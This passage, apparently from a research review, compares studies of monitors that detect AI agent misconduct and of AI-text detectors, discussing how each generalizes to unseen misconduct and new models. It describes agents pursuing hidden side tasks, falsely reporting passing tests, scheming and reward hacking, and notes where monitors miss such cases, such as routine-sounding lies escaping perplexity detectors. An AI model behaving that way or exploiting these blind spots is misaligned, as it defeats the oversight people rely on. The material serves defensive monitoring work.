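The high figure for controlling behavior may be weak evidence of generalization, because those examples are manipulative answers to ordinary chat prompts, which is close to what the training set already contained. Insecure code, by contrast, is very different from an offensive chat reply. When Feng and colleagues had a language model check for overlap, it matched 7.8% of the training conversations to the description of controlling behavior, the highest share for any of the seven kinds, though they attributed most such matches to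 the checker's mistakes.

### Variety or resemblance

Feng and colleagues added more kinds of misconduct to the training set, and recall often rose on the kinds still missing from it. But when the added and missing kinds are similar, the improvement is only weak evidence that variety itself helps. For example, training on hidden function calls might make a monitor better at catching lies about function calls because the two sets look alike.

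To separate the two explanations, they used the six other kinds of misconduct in two ways. For the "union", they trained six classifiers, each on the original data plus one of the six kinds, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. For "all-but-one", they trained a single classifier on the original data plus all six kinds. If $D_i$ is the omitted kind, $S^j$ the score from the classifier that saw kind $j$, and $S^{-i}$ the score from the one that saw everything except kind $i$, the two recalls are

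$$\Pr_{x\sim D_i}\left[S^j(x) > t^j \text{ for some } j \neq i\right] \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_{x\sim D_i}\left[S^{-i}(x) > t^{-i}\right]$$

where each $t$ is that classifier's own threshold for a 1% FPR. Both methods benefit if one of the six sets happens to resemble the omitted kind. Only the single classifier can learn something from the combination. The results for Gemma 2 9B, as percentages of misconduct caught, were:

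| Omitted kind | Original data only | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 68.6 | 61.2 |
| Lies about function calls | 0.6 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| Hidden function calls | 2.8 | 23.5 | 40.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 58.4 | 81.6 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 58.8 | 58.2 |
| Controlling behavior | 82.7 | 90.7 | 88.5 |
| Average of the seven | 31.3 | 47.0 | 51.8 |

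The combination clearly helped with scheming and hidden function calls. For the other five kinds, it made little difference or did worse than the union. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on variety alone, and results from the other base models support this. When they repeated the experiment on six models, all-but-one had the higher recall in only 19 of the 42 comparisons. With every model, its recall was higher for scheming and lower for controlling behavior.

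The comparison puts variety at a disadvantage, though. The union flags a conversation if any of its six classifiers does, and each may wrongly flag 1% of safe ones, so its combined FPR could be anywhere from 1% to 6%. The single classifier is held to 1%, so a tie is a modest win for it. A fair test would have tightened the union's thresholds until its total FPR was also 1%.

Adding more kinds of misbehavior to the training data can also reduce the benefit of a useful kind. With Qwen2.5-32B as the base model, adding only the hidden function calls raised recall on lies about function calls from 0.6% to 27.6%. Adding all six other kinds, including the hidden function calls, raised it to only 7.3%.

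The sets that Feng and colleagues added contain only misconduct, so the gains between the two function-call sets could also come from the classifier learning to treat function calls as a sign of misconduct. The FPR would hardly reveal this, because they measured false positives on safe chat conversations. A team that adds misconduct from a new kind of task should also add harmless transcripts of that kind of task, and count false positives on those separately.

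### Borrowing from a neighboring task

Resemblance makes it harder for a researcher to isolate the effect of variety, but someone building a monitor can make use of it. Martin and Roger had about 50,000 synthetic conversations in which users did or did not seek help with cyberattacks, but they wanted to catch AI agents that do dangerous things nobody asked for. Their agent transcripts came from *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026). These agents worked in real code sandboxes, and some had a secret side task. The transcripts don't show the side task being assigned, so a monitor has to recognize it from what the agent does.

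Martin and Roger fine-tuned Qwen3 models on the cyberattack conversations alone, then gave them a new prompt describing misconduct by agents. They measured how much of the possible improvement this recovered:

$$\frac{A_{\text{cyber}} - A_0}{A_{\text{agent}} - A_0}$$

Here $A_0$ is the AUROC of the model before any training, $A_{\text{cyber}}$ is its AUROC after training on cyberattack conversations, and $A_{\text{agent}}$ is its AUROC after training on agent transcripts. The ratio was 75%. For example, if the untrained model had scored 0.70 and training on agent transcripts had raised that to 0.90, training on cyberattack conversations would have raised it to 0.85.

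The 75% is high for data in which a different party is misbehaving, partly because the comparison model had to transfer as well. Martin and Roger trained it on two of the agent environments and tested everything on two others. If they had trained it on data from the test environments, it would probably have performed better, and the percentage would have been lower.

Cyberattack conversations transferred best of the unrelated datasets Martin and Roger tried. Conversations about chemical weapons helped less with catching dangerous agents. Training on movie reviews labeled positive or negative unexpectedly improved results on a different test, in which the monitor had to spot reasoning that secretly included an unrelated math problem. They attribute part of this gain to the untrained model's badly calibrated scores on that test. Some apparent transfer between kinds of misconduct may therefore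 come from a model learning to give usable yes-or-no scores.

Borrowed data also helped when the target data was merely scarce. With the number of agent transcripts fixed, adding cyberattack conversations was still improving performance at 14 conversations per transcript. Despite this imbalance, the result wasn't just a cyberattack classifier, possibly because each example came with the prompt for its own task.

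Studies of other classifiers show that training on some risk topics does not always prepare a classifier for others. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed four randomly chosen topics from its classifier's training data. The classifier did about as well as before on three of them, but its accuracy on the fourth, copyright violations, fell to 62.2%. Requests for different kinds of violence or fraud may share signs of bad intent that can be absent from a request to reproduce a novel.

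*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a similar limit for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. A detector trained on either flattery or needlessly long answers worked on both, but detecting cheating on coding tests required training data on that behavior. The misbehavior itself generalized more widely than the detectors did. Training a model to cheat on code raised its rate of flattery from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training it to flatter raised its rate of cheating on code from 4.2% to 28.3%. A new model that has learned one form of reward hacking may therefore have learned others, including some that a monitor for the first form would miss.

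### When a monitor learns the wrong task

Training on one kind of misconduct can also make a monitor worse at judging another. Martin and Roger use the term "sticking" for cases where a monitor gets a new question about data that resembles its training data, but still answers the question it was trained on. This happened to the model that flagged harmful requests when prompted to check whether the user was French, a question it had answered correctly before training. Sticking didn't affect their tests on agents, because the agent transcripts looked so different from the cyberattack conversations.

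"Overflowing" is when a monitor flags things outside the task it was given. Martin and Roger trained a model to say whether a conversation involved a cyberattack, and it began to answer yes for chemical weapons and misinformation as well. Every harmful conversation in its training data involved a cyberattack, so the model could fit the data equally well by answering "is this harmful?" instead of the question in the prompt.

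A monitor that overflows, flagging harms that neighbor the one it was trained on, is a problem for an operator who sends cyberattacks to one group of reviewers and chemical threats to another. It helps an operator worried about misconduct that nobody has listed, and it is more or less what Feng and colleagues hoped to see in MOOD. But operators don't control how far a monitor overflows. A monitor for false test reports might begin to flag clumsy code or honest reports of failure.

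Martin and Roger largely removed both faults by training the model on general instructions after it had learned to classify, which reduced accuracy on the original task only slightly. The order matters because training averages errors over tokens. Each classification example contributed one token, the 1 or 0, while the average answer in their instruction data had about 4,000. They used 3,000 classification examples and 200,000 instruction examples, so when they shuffled everything together, the classification tokens made up fewer than four in every million, and classification improved much less. When they did all the classification training first, the improvement lasted through the instruction training in models of 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters. Giving classification errors 125 times their normal weight also worked in the smallest model.

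This test of persistence used agent transcripts as the classification data. Gains from cyberattack conversations might be less likely to last, especially if they come partly from overflowing, which the instruction training is meant to correct. A team that relies on data from another task should measure performance on the target task again after the second stage.

### Large mixtures with uneven results

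In 2026, Sinha and colleagues trained deliberative monitors, which are language models that look for scheming. Scheming here means pursuing an unauthorized goal while hiding it. The monitors see an agent's actions but not its private reasoning. They cite what the agent did and argue for both an innocent and a guilty reading before giving a score, unlike a classifier that outputs a single digit.

Sinha and colleagues began with 1,350 synthetic transcripts from STRIDE, a pipeline that Storf and colleagues built. They expanded this to 8,688 examples in steps, adding transcripts from a second synthetic pipeline, then covert sabotage in code, then agents misbehaving in a command shell. They tested each monitor on six datasets of agent misconduct that were absent from training. The full mixture did somewhat better than STRIDE alone, but performance didn't improve at every step. The largest gains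 came from the code sabotage and the shell sessions, which were the data least like STRIDE.

The experiment doesn't quite show that a builder should always add whatever differs most from the data already in hand. The training set grew more than sixfold as it widened, and some of the improvement may have come from size alone. When Sinha and colleagues enlarged a mixture with fixed proportions from 204 examples to 8,688, performance also tended to rise, quickly at first and then more slowly. Their tests also included agents that sabotage research code or work on cloud infrastructure, and the shell sessions may resemble some of those tests more than STRIDE's synthetic software-engineering scenarios do. The shell sessions may therefore have helped partly because they resembled the tests, and not only because they differed from the earlier data.

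*AutoMonitor-Bench* seems at first to be the most discouraging of the large experiments. Yang, Hu and colleagues assembled 153,581 training examples of two broad kinds of misconduct: violations of safety rules or permissions, and answers distorted by flattery or misleading hints. They fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and tested it on a kind of misconduct absent from the training set, specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in how its work will be judged. In one test case, the prompt reveals that nobody will check the references, and the model invents some.

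The model missed 49% of the gaming in coding tasks before training and 70% after training on everything. Yang, Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, and its miss rate rose from 43% to 78%.

But the 4-billion-parameter model's false alarms on the same coding tasks fell from 35% to 7%. The training had made it more reluctant to flag anything in these tasks, and a stricter threshold alone would have reduced both its false alarms and the share of misconduct it caught. On a sample with equal numbers of bad and harmless transcripts, it would have been right 58% of the time before training and 61.5% after. In question-answering tasks, it missed about as much gaming as before (35% against 33%), while false alarms dropped from 11% to 2%. So the training may have helped slightly with unfamiliar misconduct. Without AUROCs, or recall at a matched FPR, we can't tell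 how much of the change came from ranking transcripts better and how much from a shift in the threshold.

Training on a single kind of misconduct made the same problems more extreme. A monitor trained only on insecure code caught nearly all the insecure code in the test set but missed 86% of the gaming in coding tasks, so training on one kind of misconduct in code was not enough to catch another. A monitor trained on flattery in question answering missed only 7% of that gaming, but it also flagged 89% of the harmless transcripts.

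Newer evidence is more encouraging. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets related to reward hacking. It tested transfer on six of them by leaving out one at a time and fine-tuning a detector on the others. Fine-tuning raised the average AUROC on five of the six omitted datasets. This transfer is easier than the kind *AutoMonitor-Bench* tests, because several of the datasets contain the same behaviors, such as writing the expected answers directly into a program. The detector may therefore have trained on the same kind of misconduct that the omitted dataset contains.

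Quan and colleagues also found that accuracy varied by type of task. They gave six language models a prompt describing reward hacking, with no further training. The four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two datasets of long tool-using sessions than on the other datasets. The datasets also differ in other ways, including the mix of behaviors and the source of the labels, so length and tool use may not be the whole cause. Still, a monitor for coding agents will mostly be used on long tool-using sessions, and short question-and-answer examples may be a poor substitute for them in training.

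### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement is explained by how closely the nearest training data resembled the test. Requests for cyberattacks and sabotage by a coding agent share vocabulary and some techniques. In MOOD, very little of the training data resembled a web application with a security flaw in its database query. Even after Feng and colleagues added all six other kinds of misconduct, recall on insecure code stayed below 5% with five of the six base models and reached only 10% with the sixth.

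The monitors also differed in how much information they had about the misconduct at test time. Martin and Roger changed the prompt to describe the new misconduct, so their models could use their existing knowledge of sabotage. The main classifiers in MOOD had no such prompt, only an "unsafe" output whose meaning they had to learn from the training examples. *AutoMonitor-Bench* is between the two, with a prompt about misbehavior in general. Martin and Roger's setup is therefore closer to the situation of an operator who can name the misconduct in advance, and MOOD's to that of one who can't.

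Stronger starting models probably help, but the evidence is patchy. In MOOD, average recall rose with model size in both families, from 29% to 36% in one and from 30% to 40% in the other. Most of the monitors in these experiments are small and, by late 2026, old. A current model may recognize many kinds of misconduct from a description alone, in which case training data would improve it less and badly chosen data could do more damage.

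The choice of measure can make the same monitor look good or bad. Training on cyberattacks raised the AUROC of Martin and Roger's 8-billion-parameter model from 0.84 to 0.94 when it reasoned before giving a verdict. If the scores of bad and harmless transcripts followed two normal distributions of equal width, recall at an FPR of 1% would rise from about 18% to 45%. At an FPR of 0.02%, even the better monitor would catch only about 9% of bad transcripts. These figures are rough because real scores aren't normally distributed, but they show that an excellent AUROC on one benchmark can be compatible with recall like MOOD's. Sinha and colleagues' main measure covers FPRs up to 20%, which is also far higher than a busy service could accept.

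### Flagging whatever looks unfamiliar

Since no training set will cover every kind of misconduct, Feng and colleagues tried adding detectors that ignore whether a conversation is harmful and measure only how unusual it is. One uses the classifier's own activations. They recorded its final-layer activations on safe training conversations and computed their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. A new conversation with activations $z$ then gets the score

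$$D = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

This is the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far $z$ lies from the average, and gives more weight to directions in which safe conversations hardly vary. Another detector is a language model fine-tuned on safe conversations. Its score is its perplexity on a new conversation, which is high when it predicts the words badly.

Feng and colleagues added a multiple of the detector's score to the classifier's score. They chose the largest multiple that didn't reduce recall on familiar misconduct, so they never tuned it on the unseen kinds. With the Mahalanobis distance as the detector, average recall on the benchmark rose from 39% to 45%. On the seven unseen kinds alone, it rose from 31% to 38%, or to 39% with both detectors. With both detectors, a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier slightly outperformed a 32-billion-parameter classifier from the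 same family that had no detector.

These are decent gains for methods that need no examples of the new misconduct, though training on the six other kinds had raised average recall on the omitted kind to 52%. The detectors helped most on jailbreaks (from 46% to 70% with both detectors) and scheming (from 37% to 51%). They helped very little on insecure code or lies about function calls, where no combination of classifier and detector based on Gemma 2 9B caught more than 3%. A lie about a function call may be one unremarkable sentence, and the perplexity score averages over the entire conversation. "All tests pass" is a very predictable sentence for a coding agent, so a perplexity detector would probably do badly on the team's problem too.

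The gains also shrank at stricter thresholds. At an FPR of 0.5%, the best combination raised the benchmark's average by only 2.3 percentage points.

The larger drawback is false alarms when harmless data changes. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, which was practically absent from training. The classifier alone flagged none of them. With the Mahalanobis distance added, it flagged 98.4%, even though the threshold was set for a false positive rate of 1% on familiar conversations. The perplexity detector flagged 10.9%. When they added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to compute the Mahalanobis distance, false alarms fell to 7.6% and average recall stayed at 45%.

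A new model's transcripts may be unfamiliar in the same way, though less so. On the day of release, an anomaly detector could flag a large share of the model's ordinary work, and the team would have no harmless examples from that model to correct the detector with. The Swahili result suggests that a few dozen examples might greatly reduce the false alarms, but 7.6% is still far too many for a busy service. Someone also has to check that the examples are harmless, because if any contain misconduct, the detector will treat similar misconduct as normal.

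### Choosing behaviors for the false-report monitor

For the coding team, the misbehavior most similar to a false test report is any other claim that the command log contradicts. For example, an agent might falsely say that a build succeeded, that a code checker found nothing, that it deployed a new version or that it changed a file. A monitor can catch all of these by comparing the report with the log, so they are better candidates for new labels than chemical weapons or flattery. But a monitor trained on one kind of lie may not catch another, so the team should still spend much of its labeling budget on test results.

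Each kind of misbehavior added to the training set needs harmless examples of the same task. If the agent lies about the outcome in every deployment example, the monitor can learn to flag all deployments. The team should include agents that deployed successfully and said so, and agents that failed and admitted it. It should also keep the sessions long and full of tool calls, like those the monitor will check in practice.

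The team can test whether variety helps on its own data before collecting more. If it has labeled five kinds of false claim, it can leave one out, train one combined monitor on the other four and a separate monitor on each of the four, and compare recall on the omitted kind. It should set the thresholds so that the four separate monitors together flag no more harmless transcripts than the combined monitor does. It can then repeat the test, leaving out each kind in turn. If the combined monitor has higher recall on most of the omitted kinds, another kind of false claim is probably worth collecting. If nearly all the gain comes from one of the kinds used in training, more examples of that kind are a better use of the budget. If nothing helps, the omitted kind needs its own labels.

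Misconduct that a monitor can't recognize by comparing a report with a log, such as writing insecure code, should have its own data and perhaps its own monitor. Multiple monitors must share one limit on false alarms. If reviewers can handle a total false positive rate of 0.02%, four monitors get an average of 0.005% each. The average can be higher if the monitors tend to flag the same harmless transcripts.

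If a language model will judge several kinds of misconduct, the team should include a description of the relevant kind with every training example and give the model general instruction training afterward. The team can check for sticking by giving the finished monitor familiar transcripts with an unrelated question, such as whether the agent used Python. To check for overflowing, the team can use transcripts in which the agent wrote poor code but reported the results honestly.

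An anomaly detector is better for choosing which of the new model's transcripts people read first than for blocking responses. Reviewers could label the few hundred most unusual transcripts from the first days, plus a random sample, because the detector would miss a false report that sounds routine.

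## Which generating models to include

After deciding which false claims to label, the coding team has to choose which models' transcripts to label. It could take all 20,000 transcripts from the model its customers use most, or 1,000 from each of twenty models. Most of the evidence on this choice comes from detectors of AI-written text. The results seem contradictory at first, because some detectors work almost as well on a model family missing from their training data, while others miss most of the text from a later model by the same developer.

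### Leaving out a whole family

For *LLMTrace*, Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) collected human and AI-written texts in English and Russian, using 38 models as generators. In leave-one-family-out tests, they trained a detector without any model from one developer's family, then tested it on a model from that family. At a threshold that flagged 1% of human texts, recall on a DeepSeek model was 94.1% with the family in training and 94.7% without it. For Llama the figures were 93.4% and 93.2%, and for Mistral 85.9% and 84.6%. The F1 score fell by at most 1.1 points.

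This test was easier than it sounds. The texts covered the same subjects as the training data and came from the same kinds of prompt, so only the generator was new. Even the generator wasn't always very different from those in the training data. The DeepSeek model was R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek made by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the output of its own R1. Tolstykh and colleagues removed only the DeepSeek family from the training data, so the detector still trained on text from other Qwen models.

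Leaving a family out of training can hurt detection much more on MAGE, a benchmark with human texts from ten sources and AI texts from 27 mostly older models in seven families. In *Breaking the Generator Barrier*, Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned BERT, a small language model often used as the basis for classifiers, to detect AI text. They used 20 of the MAGE models and trained on six families at a time. On a balanced test set, where guessing gets 50%, the detector's accuracy on the seventh family was 97% for EleutherAI's models, 79% for OpenAI's and 61% for Google's FLAN-T5. Training on six families doesn't help much if none of them resembles the seventh. Unlike the other families, FLAN-T5 has a separate encoder for the prompt, which may partly explain the low accuracy.

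Training on text from one generator is sometimes enough for a detector to work on other models. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained detectors on answers from ChatGPT alone and tested them on answers from five open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. A detector based on the language model RoBERTa had an AUROC between 0.976 and 0.993 on all five when the questions came from the same collection as in training.

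Model family names are only a rough guide to which models write alike. Baidya and colleagues also trained simpler classifiers on text from one open model at a time. A classifier trained on Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.941 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller model from the same release. One trained on Llama 2 got only 0.818 on Llama 3.1, which came out a year later.

Measuring how similar two models' texts are doesn't obviously work better. Baidya and colleagues used a language model's representations to compute the distance between ChatGPT's text and each new model's text, expecting the more distant models to be harder to detect. But the two Qwen models, which were among the closest to ChatGPT, caused the largest losses. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, so the result doesn't show that closer models are harder to detect, but it gives a team no reason to choose its training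 models by this kind of distance.

### Older and newer releases

The team's monitor will always have to work on models newer than the ones it trained on. *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection* (David, 2026), a University of Waterloo master's thesis, tested this with four OpenAI and four Anthropic models. David trained a separate RoBERTa detector on each model's text and tested it on text from the other models in the same family. The table gives recall at a 1% FPR, averaged over ten training runs.

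| Older and newer model | Trained on older, tested on newer | Trained on newer, tested on older |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | 92% | 89% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 | 57% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 and o4-mini | 22% | 56% |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 81% | 80% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 53% | 76% |
| Claude 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet | 69% | 58% |
| Claude 3 Opus and 3.7 Sonnet | 55% | 43% |
| Claude 3 Opus and 4 Sonnet | 58% | 48% |
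| Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 79% | 81% |
| Claude 3.5 and 4 Sonnet | 85% | 87% |
| Claude 3.7 and 4 Sonnet | 88% | 92% |

David concludes that detectors trained on newer models transfer better to older ones than the reverse. The larger gaps between OpenAI models clearly fit this pattern, and they may understate the difference, because David had about 4,000 examples per type of text for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o but only 667 for GPT-4.1 and 800 for o4-mini. But all three pairs with Claude 3 Opus show the opposite pattern, and the remaining pairs differ by four points or less.

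Age may not be the cause even where the pattern holds. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o4-mini in the same month, yet the detector trained on o4-mini caught 96% of GPT-4.1's text, while the detector trained on GPT-4.1 caught only 75% of o4-mini's. o4-mini is a reasoning model, and Opus belongs to a larger tier than Sonnet, so differences in model type or size could explain these asymmetries just as well as release dates do.

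For someone building a monitor, the age of the training model matters more than which direction works better. Recall on o4-mini was 22% after training on GPT-3.5, 53% after GPT-4o and 75% after GPT-4.1. Recall on Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 58% to 85% and then 88% as the training model got newer. If a team can include only one model from a family, these results support choosing the latest.

David also trained detectors on several models together, but the results varied so much between runs that they are weak evidence on whether mixing families hurts detection. At a 0.1% FPR, a detector trained on the four OpenAI models caught 73% of GPT-4o's text on average, and one trained on all eight models caught 38%. Each average covers only three training runs, and the runs of the eight-model detector caught 8%, 16% and 90%. The comparison also doesn't test whether mixing families helps with an unseen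 model, because every model in it was in the training data.

### A new generator or a new topic

People often use a new model for new purposes, so the generator and the subject matter can change together. Baidya and colleagues' detector based on DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, did well on the question collection it was trained on. On a second collection, ELI5, its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.61 for all five new models. This was their worst result, and they attribute it to the subject matter.

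A change of topic probably doesn't explain the collapse. ELI5's questions come from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and that forum also supplied 69% of the question-and-answer pairs in the training collection. The same detector had an AUROC of 0.876 on ELI5 when the AI answers came from Mistral-7B. It gave ELI5's human answers an average score of 0.85 out of 1, and Mistral's answers more than 0.999. Because nearly all the scores are near the top of the scale, the AUROC depends on tiny differences between them. The collapse may have more to do with this detector's scores, or with how the two collections were formatted, than with a harder topic.

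In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) tested detectors using seven language models and four kinds of text (scientific abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions). They changed either the model or the kind of text between training and testing, and held the other fixed. Changing the model usually lowered accuracy only a little, except that detectors trained on Qwen or Solar models did poorly on Llama. Changing the kind of text lowered accuracy more. Detectors trained on abstracts were right only 57% of the time on news, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

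On the MAGE benchmark, switching to an unseen model family and switching to an unseen kind of text lowered classifiers' scores by about the same amount. El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, added newer models to the benchmark and trained simple classifiers on 284 measurable features of the text. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for human and AI text, averaged 0.74 for classifiers trained and tested on the same model family, and 0.62 for classifiers trained on every family except the one in the test. The corresponding averages for kinds of text were 0.90 and 0.80.

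The choice of models probably explains some of the disagreement. Xia and colleagues used large chat models released within about a year of each other, whereas MAGE mixes chat models with much older and smaller ones that mostly just continue a text. A team whose candidates are all current coding agents is closer to the first situation, so its monitor may lose more accuracy on new kinds of task than on a new model, which is a reason not to spend the whole budget on generating models.

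When both the model family and the kind of text were new, El Attar and colleagues' classifiers had an average macro F1 of 0.60 but an average AUROC of 0.95. They still ranked AI text above human text most of the time, but the threshold was misplaced. Moving the threshold doesn't always help at a strict FPR. David tested Binoculars, a detector that needs no training on labeled examples, on GPT-4o's academic writing. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.88 but detected none of the AI text at a 1% FPR.

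### The same generator can be easy or hard

Which model families are hard to detect depends on the detector. When Pu and colleagues left EleutherAI's models out of training, BERT detected them with 97% accuracy, its best result on any held-out family. When El Attar and colleagues left out the same family, their classifier had its worst result, a macro F1 of 0.53. The two groups sampled MAGE differently and used different measures, but this seems unlikely to explain why the easiest family for one detector was the hardest for the other.

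Tolstykh and colleagues trained two detectors on the same data for a separate task, locating AI-written passages inside human texts. One detector had an F1 of 0.89 on passages by GigaChat, a Russian model, and the other had an F1 of 0.47. The two detectors' rankings of 28 generators by difficulty had a correlation of only 0.40.

Which new models a detector misses also depends on its training data. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) tested two detectors on models released after the detectors' training data was collected. The one trained on a dataset from the PAN competition missed 23% of GPT-5.2's texts but under 1% of those from DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The other, trained on a larger dataset from the COLING conference, missed 3% of GPT-5.2's texts and 18% of Gemini's.

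The COLING detector's low miss rates are weak evidence of transfer, because it also flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts (74%) in its own test set. A detector that flags that much human writing will catch most AI writing even if it has learned nothing general.

A team therefore has to test its own monitor to decide which models to get data for, rather than look up which models are hard. If it is still choosing between two classifier architectures, it should run the leave-one-family-out test on both.

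### Which features of the text transfer

Several research teams have tried to explain these results by measuring features of the text. El Attar and colleagues removed one group of features at a time and retrained their classifiers. Lexical richness, roughly how varied the vocabulary is, was the only group whose removal consistently hurt performance on unseen families. The usefulness of the other groups, such as grammar, emotion and named entities, depended on the family.

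Whether AI or human text has the richer vocabulary can vary between datasets. A common measure of richness is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. In the averages that Pudasaini and colleagues report, this ratio was higher for AI texts than for human texts in the PAN data (0.590 against 0.555) but lower in the COLING data (0.608 against 0.626). The ratio also tends to fall as a text gets longer, so differences in length can hide a difference in vocabulary or make one appear where none exists.

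Xia and colleagues looked for features that predict transfer between particular models. For each feature they took the average in human text minus the average in AI text, which can be written $f$, and computed the shift between training and test data:

$$\Delta_f = f_{\text{train}} - f_{\text{test}}$$

They then correlated the shifts with the detectors' accuracy. For transfer between models, the strongest correlation was with the past tense for DeBERTa (0.42) and with the pronoun "it" for RoBERTa (0.39), followed by the active voice (0.37). These correlations remained significant after a correction for testing 80 features. No correlation remained significant for transfer between kinds of text.

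A correlation of 0.42 accounts for about 17% of the variation in accuracy. The method also mostly misses features that hurt transfer equally in both directions, because swapping the training model and the test model reverses the sign of $\Delta_f$. If a detector trained on model A does badly on model B, and one trained on B does equally badly on A, the two results cancel out in the correlation. The method therefore mainly picks up features that go with better transfer in one direction than in the other.

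Pudasaini and colleagues give the clearest example of a shortcut. The most important feature for their COLING detector was the number of paragraphs. Among the texts it classified correctly, the AI texts had a median of one paragraph and the human texts had a median of 17. Such a detector will score a model's answers as more human if the model breaks them into paragraphs.

Pudasaini and colleagues' PAN detector relied most on the variety of parts of speech, but that measurement looks faulty. They define it as the Shannon entropy of the part-of-speech tags and report averages of about 2 in the PAN data and 12 in the COLING data. An entropy of 12 bits would require at least 4,096 different tags, but standard English taggers use a few dozen. They probably computed the feature differently for the two datasets, which could explain some of the detector's apparent failure to transfer between them.

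### Separating a generator's style from the label

Pu and colleagues tried to remove the generator's style during training. Their method turns each text into a vector with BERT, then compresses it into two shorter codes. One classifier uses the first code to predict whether the text is human or AI-written, and another uses the second code to predict which generator wrote it. A penalty limits how much information each code can carry. The method then mixes some of the statistics of one code into the other and trains the classifiers to give the right answer despite the mixing. In the last stage, it adjusts each code until the other code's classifier can no longer use it.

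The paper reports accuracy gains of up to 24.2 points. That figure matches the new method's lead on the GLM family over Fast-DetectGPT, which needs no labeled training data. The gain over a plain fine-tuned BERT averaged 3.8 points and ranged from 0.3 to 8.0. It was largest on FLAN-T5, where accuracy rose from 61% to 69%, and tiny on the two families that BERT already handled well.

The three other special training methods that Pu and colleagues compared did worse. Two had lower accuracy than plain BERT on all seven families, and the third was better on four and worse on three. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly found that carefully tuned plain training was hard to beat on images. Pu and colleagues also report that their method kept improving as they added more training generators, so the method doesn't replace collecting varied data.

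Like the adversarial training that Deng and colleagues proposed, this is risky when misconduct is more common in some models than in others. A team building a misconduct monitor should first even out the share of transcripts that show misconduct across its generating models if it wants to try this.

### From AI text to misconduct

The findings about text features don't apply to misconduct monitors, since a rich vocabulary says nothing about whether the tests passed.

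The more general findings are more likely to carry over. Outputs from recent models closely related to the new one are probably better training data than outputs from distantly related models, and a threshold chosen on old models may be wrong for a new one.

It is much harder to predict how much performance a monitor will lose on unseen models. One that compares an agent's report with the command log could transfer better than any text detector, while one that relies on wording could transfer worse, because its false positive rate can change along with its recall.

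The most direct way to test whether a misconduct monitor works on a new model is to train it on some models' transcripts and test it on another model's, keeping the tasks and the kind of misconduct the same. Published experiments tend to change other things too. When Quan and colleagues held out whole datasets of reward hacking, the tasks and the mix of behaviors also changed. Feng and colleagues held out kinds of misconduct instead of models. It is therefore largely unknown how much worse a monitor performs when only the generating model is new, and the team will have to measure this.

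### Spending a fixed budget

The team should begin with a family tree of the available coding models, recording each model's developer, release date, size, base model and any model whose output the developer is known to have used in training. A model like R1-Distill-Qwen-32B belongs to two families, and the team should leave it out of the monitor's training data when testing on either family.

If the team can still choose which models write its 20,000 transcripts, a reasonable division would be:

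| Source | Models | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| The newest main model from each of six families | 6 | 12,000 |
| The previous release from the two families most likely to supply next month's model | 2 | 3,000 |
| A small model from each of two families | 2 | 2,000 |
| A seventh family, for testing only | 1 | 2,000 |
| The new model, after its release | 1 | 1,000 |

The exact numbers are a judgment call, but the evidence supports an order of priority. Current models from different families come first, because a monitor is most likely to lose a lot of performance when its training set has nothing similar to the new model. Previous releases get less of the budget because the newest model in a family usually provides better training data for its successor. They are still useful because a monitor trained on two releases may learn which habits change between them. If the team knows which developer's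 model is coming, it should move some of the budget to that developer's latest releases.

The case for including small models is weaker. Tolstykh and colleagues tested their two detectors on mixed human and AI texts, and both had an F1 below 0.5 for generators with up to 8 billion parameters, compared with more than 0.8 for the leading proprietary models. But only 32 of the test texts came from the small models, which were also rare in the training data, so the low scores may be due to rarity rather than size. If the team's customers never run small models, the team can take those 2,000 transcripts from another model family instead.

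Every model should work on the same set of tasks. If one model does all the database work and another all the web pages, the team can't tell whether a bad result comes from the model or the task. Spreading the budget over many more models would leave too few examples of bad behavior from each. If 5% of sessions contain a false report, 2,000 sessions from the test family include about 100. A measured recall of 50% would then have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

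Before buying more data, the team can check whether adding model families helps. It can train one monitor on 6,000 transcripts from two families, another on 6,000 from four, and a third on 6,000 from six, then compare their recall on the seventh family at the same FPR. Keeping the total fixed separates the effect of variety from that of volume. The team should repeat this with different choices of families and several training runs, since David's results show how misleading a single run can be.

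The test on the seventh model family should also measure recall separately on tasks that appear in the training data and tasks that don't. If recall is still rising at six families, the next examples to label should come from another family. If recall has leveled off but is much lower on the new tasks, adding more kinds of coding work is more useful than adding more models.

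## Varying sampling settings, prompts, length and fine-tunes

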